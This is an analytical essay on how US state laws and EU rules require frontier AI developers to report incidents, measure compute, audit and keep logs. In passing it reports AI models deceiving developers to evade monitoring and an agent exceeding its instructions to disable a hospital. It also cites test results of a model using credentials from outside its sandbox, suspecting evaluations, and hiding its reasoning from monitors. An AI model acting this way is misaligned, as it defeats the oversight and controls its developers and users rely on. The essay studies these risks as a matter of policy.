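California, New York and Illinois wrote their new laws on frontier models for much larger disasters than Adam Raine's death, so the laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report the conversations that preceded it. The European Union's rules for similar models, which took effect in August 2025, cover more incidents, including those that cause a single death.

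No agency had regulated frontier models before, so lawmakers had no equivalent of the EEO-1 or HMDA to adopt. If oversight relies on old records mainly because they are available, lawmakers should have had a freer choice here than in hiring or credit. They created new duties, but based them largely on documents that developers already published and on measures that were taken from computing, cybersecurity and accounting or closely resemble those used in these fields.

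### What developers have to report

The three state laws share most of their definitions. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

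A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to, changes or copies the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

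The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) list the same four. The EU's AI Act instead uses the term "serious incident", which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance. The term includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to demonstrate compliance, adds deadlines and detailed procedures.

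| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training compute above | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | No revenue threshold |
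| What triggers a report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four | Any serious incident |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| First yearly summary for lawmakers | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | Not in the Code |

In all three states, a developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident reports are exempt from public records laws. The yearly summaries will contain only anonymised totals, and if a handful of developers report one or two incidents between them, a state may be able to publish little without identifying anyone.

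### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to test the security of its network. The agent goes further than the company intended and disables the computers of a hospital in Dublin for four days. A patient dies because the ambulance has to drive to a more distant hospital, and repairs cost €40 million. The developer of the agent's underlying model sells the model in all four jurisdictions and learns of the incident on June 1, 2027.

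The agent arguably escaped its user's control and caused a death, so the developer should report the incident as a loss of control. It must report to New York and Illinois by June 4 and to California by June 16. It must report to the EU's AI Office by June 3 if the disruption counts as serious and irreversible, and otherwise by June 11, because the Code allows ten days after a death.

Small changes to the story produce very different results.

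| What happened | Three state laws | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its instructions, and a patient died | Report | Report within 2 or 10 days |
| A criminal directed the attack, and a patient died | Probably no report | Report within 2 or 10 days |
| The agent exceeded its instructions, but nobody was hurt | Probably no report | Report within 2 or 15 days if the damage is serious enough |
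| A thief copied the model's weights, but nobody was hurt | No report | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |

In the second row, the model did what its user wanted, so nobody lost control of it, and the harm is far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. A cautious developer might still report the incident, reasoning that a risk that could have killed 50 people had materialised, even though the attack killed one. The state laws don't define "loss of control". The EU rules are also open to interpretation, and Latham & Watkins' *GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the EU's Code does not answer.

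The last row shows how politics narrowed the American laws. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the bill that New York's legislature first passed required developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The bill also required them to report a model acting without a user's request. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced most of the text with California's. A developer would normally learn of a theft from its own security staff, so missing data can't explain why New York stopped requiring reports of thefts that injure nobody.

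### Training compute

All four sets of rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models to cover. Developers already track this figure because they pay for the computers and because it helps them predict how well a model will perform. The Code's glossary defines a "scaling law" as a systematic relationship between a quantity such as training compute and a model's performance.

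A developer can calculate the figure from its own purchasing and engineering records. Suppose it uses 30,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

30,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

This model is just above the American threshold. It would have passed the EU's threshold, which is a tenth as high, within ten days of training. The training run takes 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at $2 each.

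Lawmakers at first drew on the cost records openly. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have estimated the cost from the average market price of rented computing, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original bill also had a $100 million threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A price threshold is flawed because a fall in the price of computing can exempt a model that is just as capable. At $1 an hour, the model in the example would cost $72 million and fall outside the law. The final state laws kept the threshold for operations and dropped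 the one for cost.

Developers can estimate compute before training begins, when harm cannot yet be counted, so they know early whether the law will apply. But compute is only a proxy for danger. It does not reflect how many people use a model or what they use it for, and a smaller model may be more dangerous if it is more capable at harmful tasks. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

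A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that the rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures of capability.

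### Biological and cyber tests

Large developers in the three states must assess the catastrophic risks of each covered model and publish summaries of the results. Each developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a published safety framework and chooses how to measure those capabilities, since the laws do not prescribe tests.

Developers and researchers testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks had a ready source of tasks in "capture the flag" contests, in which teams of security specialists race to find text hidden in a vulnerable system. *Cybench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test, took its 40 tasks from four such contests. Organisers had also recorded how long the fastest team took to solve each task, which gave researchers a measure of difficulty. Borrowing from the contests was sensible because it provided realistic problems and a human baseline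 with little effort. But contest problems have a known solution, and the contest records do not show how much damage an attacker could do to a hospital or a power company.

Biology had no such contest, so specialists wrote 322 questions about practical laboratory problems for the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025). The format resembles a university exam, which makes it easy to mark and to compare with experts' scores. A high score shows that a model can give useful advice, but a person would also need equipment, materials and skill to act on it. The test counts against a strong version of the claim that existing data decides what oversight measures, because the researchers had no suitable data and created their own.

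Governments grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together in military and emergency planning long before they regulated AI. The state laws use the same group but don't cite an older list, so the resemblance doesn't show that they copied one. The EU Code requires developers to assess four risks in every case: these weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Only the first two already had established fields with their own tests or hazard lists, so a developer that wants to measure manipulation has much less to start from.

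### Where the deadlines came from

The deadlines for reporting incidents closely resemble those for data breaches and faulty products. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. A 2022 US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure sets the same limit, counted from when the company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred. New York and Illinois also allow 72 hours from when a developer has grounds for a "reasonable belief". The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, though neither state's law cites cybersecurity rules as the source of its wording.

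The EU's deadlines probably follow a different model, its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which gives manufacturers two days to report a serious threat to public health, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. The Code uses the same three deadlines and adds a five-day one for serious cybersecurity breaches. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares the overall approach to that of the GDPR's breach notices.

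In finance, older rules directly limit what companies would report about AI. Banks in the EU already report major computer failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. To avoid duplicate reports, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems would require a separate AI report from a financial company only if the incident affected fundamental rights, as a discriminatory loan decision would, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Anyone counting AI incidents in banking would then find discriminatory decisions in one set of records and outages in another. The guidance does not apply to general-purpose models, but it is the best-documented example of how an old reporting system determines what a new AI record contains.

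Rules written for breaches and product faults also suit events that happen at a particular time. Each state's reporting form must include the date of the incident, such as the day a hospital was hacked. But if a model gives slightly worse medical advice to patients who write in poor English, nobody could say when the incident occurred, and the reporting period might never start.

### Internal controls and outside auditors

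In finance, internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate and prevent fraud, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. An outside auditor checks that they exist and work. AI companies are promising a similar arrangement. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

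The Illinois law borrows directly from financial auditing, whereas the White House's language only resembles it. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The law firm MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* describes this as "a model borrowed from financial and data privacy regulation". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares it with the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Some of those audits checked whether platforms had filed their records more carefully than they checked whether the records were true.

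Financial auditing has supports that AI auditing lacks. A financial auditor can compare a company's ledger with statements from its bank. An AI auditor in Illinois can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised and that the right manager approved a release, but will seldom have an outside record to check the test results against. Cen and Alur (2024) also point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that official bodies oversee financial auditors in the United States and Britain. Illinois has not created such a body for AI auditors.

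Cen and Alur argue that an auditor should at least be able to send a model their own queries and see the answers, because this evidence comes from the system itself. Illinois gives auditors the materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted documents, but does not mention queries. The developer may forbid copying and restrict note-taking to protect its secrets. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers amended the rules on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and confidential information after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns.

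The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do in New York City, although Illinois forbids making payment depend on the result. More fundamentally, the audit tests whether a developer has complied with the law's transparency rules and with its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework will find it easier to pass than one with a precise framework. In New York and Illinois, a developer can be fined up to $1 million the first time it fails to follow its own framework.

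### Logs, accounts and written reasoning

Developers can report only the misuse or misbehaviour they discover, and they rely on three kinds of record to find it. Usage logs contain what people asked a model and what it answered or did. Account data, such as payment details, help establish who was asking. Companies need both anyway to run the service and bill customers. The third kind is the reasoning that many models write out step by step before they answer, which staff or a monitoring program can read.

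Logs can reveal serious misuse that the state laws would not require anyone to report. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Anthropic found accounts using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, banned the accounts and notified the victims. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the campaign probably would not have met its definition of a critical safety incident anyway, because no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses are known. The public learned of the campaign because Anthropic kept and read its logs and chose to publish what it found.

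Such evidence can disappear quickly. The EU Code warns that information about the lead-up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer hears of it. Developers that follow the Code must keep what they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. SB 53 sets no minimum period for keeping usage logs. A reasonable argument against a long minimum is that the logs contain people's private conversations.

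All this assumes the model is hosted, meaning it runs on computers the developer or a partner controls. When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own machine, the developer may receive no logs or account data. The laws still apply to the developer, but it will have to learn of incidents from others. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers following the Code should monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems. Reports about downloaded models will therefore depend heavily on journalists, as the general lists of AI incidents do.

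Written reasoning is the newest of the three records and the least secure. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace this record. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

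If that relationship holds, the record will become less informative as developers build better models, even if nobody decides to weaken it. In hiring and credit, by contrast, regulators have had to publish proposals and invite comments before removing a record. The same problem affects reports of the fourth kind of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer. The better a model is at deception, the less likely the developer is to notice, so a year without reports could mean either that no deception occurred or that monitoring failed to detect it.

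### Which risks get figures

The most precise figures developers publish are about how their models behave in tests. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported results from a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the overall risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as "low", a qualitative judgment based on many such results.

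The improvement from 39% to 3.1% is large, and no law required Anthropic to measure it this way, but the figures describe only one artificial setting. Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The state laws exclude deception in tests designed to elicit it, so even a bad result in such a test would not trigger an incident report.

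The public gets much less detail about the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it, for example by tampering with the code for its successor. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and New York and Illinois have similar rules. These summaries are confidential, and the laws do not require them to include figures, such as how many employees use an unreleased model or how often it ignored an instruction. A developer's published safety framework may include a few paragraphs on internal use.

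The state laws' definitions exclude almost all slow harms spread across many users. If a model's bad financial advice costs ten million people $150 each, the total loss is $1.5 billion, but it does not arise from "a single incident". The EU's definition has no minimum number of victims, and the Code lists public mental health, privacy, discrimination and the environment among the risks that developers should consider. But a developer would still have to notice a pattern in millions of small losses and decide that the harm was serious enough to report.

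Effects on third parties are even harder to measure, because a developer's logs identify its users but not the people those users ask about. If a landlord pastes ten rental applications into a chatbot and asks which tenants to avoid, the log contains the landlord's question and the model's answer but doesn't show whether the landlord rejected someone unfairly.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluations by developers and outsiders, found that developers reported little on social impacts, and less over time on bias and environmental effects. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but could not supply information that only developers had, such as details of the training data.

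### Testing the lesson from hiring and credit

In hiring, credit and content moderation, the available records strongly influenced what oversight measured. Frontier models differ because their developers can produce new data quickly and cheaply. An AI company can invent a test on Monday, run a model through thousands of scenarios, and have a result by the end of the week, whereas a bank can't find out its card applicants' race by running a program overnight. Researchers built tests of laboratory knowledge in months. So the simplest form of the lesson from the older fields, that missing data is an obstacle nobody can easily remove, does not carry over to frontier models.

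The pattern fits frontier models better if the "existing record" means what developers were already publishing. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and the law made those frameworks compulsory for large developers. Under the law, a system card, which developers publish to describe a model's abilities and tests, counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Lawmakers objected that some developers reported too little or inconsistently, but they did not start from a list of harms and ask what records each would need.

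This arrangement gives developers more influence than employers had over the EEO-1, whose categories the government chose. A frontier developer writes its own thresholds, picks its tests, and holds the logs that would reveal a failure, so only the developer can easily create a record of one. It may also redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, though it has to describe and justify the redactions.

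Bargaining over the state laws is also good evidence for the political account. One version of SB 53 set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 deaths or serious injuries and would have required audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has a threshold of 50 and no audits. New York dropped its audits and whistleblower protections in negotiations, while Illinois kept both. Developers could have given an auditor the same documents in any of these states, so the available data cannot explain the different results.

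After California acted, the pattern was closer to Merry's inertia. New York adopted California's definitions within six months and repeated the finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three similar laws as a de facto national standard. Uniform definitions make compliance cheaper and will make the states' figures easier to compare. But any gap in California's list of incidents now exists in all three states, and a legislature that wants to fill it will have to argue for departing from the standard.

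The reporting forms are also taking shape. The three states ask for the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. They don't ask how many people the incident affected or how much people had used the model, which anyone calculating a rate would need. The child abuse CyberTipline shows what can happen when a form leaves such details to free text. The EU Code is more demanding and calls for the chain of events, the affected parties, the model's role and the root cause. The Commission turned these requirements into a template on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. If companies build their internal systems around that template, changing a field in five years will cost much more than changing it now.

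### The case for starting with severe risks

Lawmakers have good reasons to begin with catastrophes. A regulator can gradually improve the rules by learning from thousands of minor car crashes, but nobody should plan to learn about biological weapons that way. The companies able to cause the worst harms are also few and rich, so a law can demand a lot from them without burdening everyone else, which is one of SB 53's stated aims. Other laws, including discrimination and consumer protection law, already cover some of the smaller harms, though existing records are poorly suited to applying them.

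Familiar measures also have advantages. Companies already know their training compute, security staff know how to handle a 72-hour deadline, and auditors know how to test internal controls. New measures would have taken years to design, while the models kept improving. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's strategy as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. SB 53 grew out of a working group that Newsom convened after vetoing the earlier bill. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that the group had recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities. A broader bill might well have been vetoed too.

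Critics doubt that this evidence will be good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The plan to start with narrow reporting and expand it if the evidence justifies it is also flawed, because that evidence will come from the narrow reports. If developers report only incidents that kill, injure or come close to catastrophe, the yearly summaries will contain nothing about slow or widespread harms, and lawmakers could take that absence as a sign that they need not act.

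Records of near misses would help regulators assess severe risks. The EU Code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Developers must consider near misses when assessing risks, but the reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents. The state laws have no such category, except for deception that raises the risk of catastrophe. For other harms, regulators would need evidence outside the incident reports, such as user surveys or studies by approved researchers with access to logs.

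The states also differ in which parts of their laws agencies can recommend changing. Each year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. That review covers the computing and revenue thresholds but not the list of reportable incidents. New York and Illinois will let their agencies recommend changes to any part of the law, in reports due from 2028 and 2029.
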